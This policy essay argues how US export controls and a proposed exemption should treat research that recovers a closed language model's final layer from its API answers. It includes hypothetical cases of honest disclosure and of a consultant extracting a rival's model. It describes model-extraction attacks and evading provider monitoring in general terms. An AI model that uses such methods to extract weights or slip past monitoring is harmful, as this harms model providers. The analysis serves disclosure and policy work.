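The intrusion software entries probably don't cover the methods researchers use to measure closed models. A program that recovers a model's last layer extracts information from a computer, but it does so by sending ordinary queries and doing arithmetic on the answers. Hiding a model's probabilities is not a "protective countermeasure" under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which uses the term for techniques for running code safely. A distillation program designed to evade the provider's monitoring might come closer to the definition.

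A new export control entry for "technology for extracting models" would repeat the mistake of 2013, because providers and auditors need the same knowledge as competitors. A control on recovered weights would be narrower, but it would still need an exemption for people who report the weakness that exposed the weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed its entry for model weights as part of its November 2026 rule on data centres, so the best time to write the exemption is before any replacement takes effect.

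BIS could not copy the existing exemption for vulnerability disclosure unchanged. It would not usually cover sharing work with a foreign co-author who checks a result, because that person is not usually responsible for fixing the provider's API. It is also unclear from the exemption whether researchers keep the fundamental research exclusion while they give a provider time to make repairs, as Carlini and colleagues did for 90 days before publishing in 2024.

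Copying the safeguard in ACE could also let a model's owner deny researchers the exemption by refusing consent. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* rules out the licence exception if exporters know, or have reason to know, that someone will use an item to affect the confidentiality of information "without authorization by the owner". Recovering part of a closed model without permission arguably does this.

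A workable exemption might read as follows:

> Controls on model weights do not apply to material that a person shares to confirm, report or fix a weakness that lets users calculate a closed model's weights from its answers, provided that (a) each recipient is the model's provider, someone responsible for fixing the weakness or coordinating the repair, or a named collaborator or reviewer; (b) the material contains no more of the weights than the recipient needs for that purpose; (c) the person reports the weakness to the provider within 60 days of confirming it; and (d) the person does not know, or have reason to know, that a recipient will use the material to build or run another model. The person does not need the provider's consent. Agreeing to delay publication for up to 180 days to allow time for a repair does not make research results subject to the controls.

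Condition (b) is practical because checking that an attack works doesn't require the whole layer. For a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the team could send the recovered rows for 3,000 tokens, or 6% of the layer. If the recovery is correct, the scores for those tokens in any new answer will be a weighted sum of the sample's 2,048 columns, which would almost never be true of random scores.

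Suppose an honest team at an American university discovers that it can recover the last layer of a controlled model. It sends its co-author in Brazil the method and the 3,000 rows, and she confirms the result using fresh answers from the API. Two weeks later, the team reports the weakness to the provider and agrees to wait 90 days before publishing. The team meets all four conditions, even if the provider never replies. It would need a licence to send her the entire layer without publishing it, which is a reasonable limit because she can do her work without the full layer.

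**A dishonest user.** A consultant in California calls himself a security researcher, but a foreign AI company is paying him to recover parts of a rival's model. He sends the rival a brief report as cover, names one of his client's engineers as a collaborator and gives the engineer the whole recovered layer. He formally meets conditions (a) and (c). He fails (b) because the engineer did not need the whole layer to confirm the weakness, and (d) because he knows that his client wants to use the layer to develop a model.

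The government would still have to prove what the consultant knew. It could look for the facts covered in BIS's 2022 guidance on cybersecurity training: who the recipients are, why they are receiving training, what the exporter is giving them and what they will do with it. The consultant's invoices and messages would probably show most of this.

A more careful consultant might send only the 3,000 rows and leave no record of his client's plans. The exemption would probably cover him, but the client would get only a small fragment it could not run and a method that honest researchers could publish anyway. Accepting this risk is better than requiring every honest team to apply for a licence. The balance would change if researchers learned to recover complete models from their answers. BIS could then exempt recovered weights only when researchers send them to the provider, while still letting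 researchers discuss the method with foreign colleagues.
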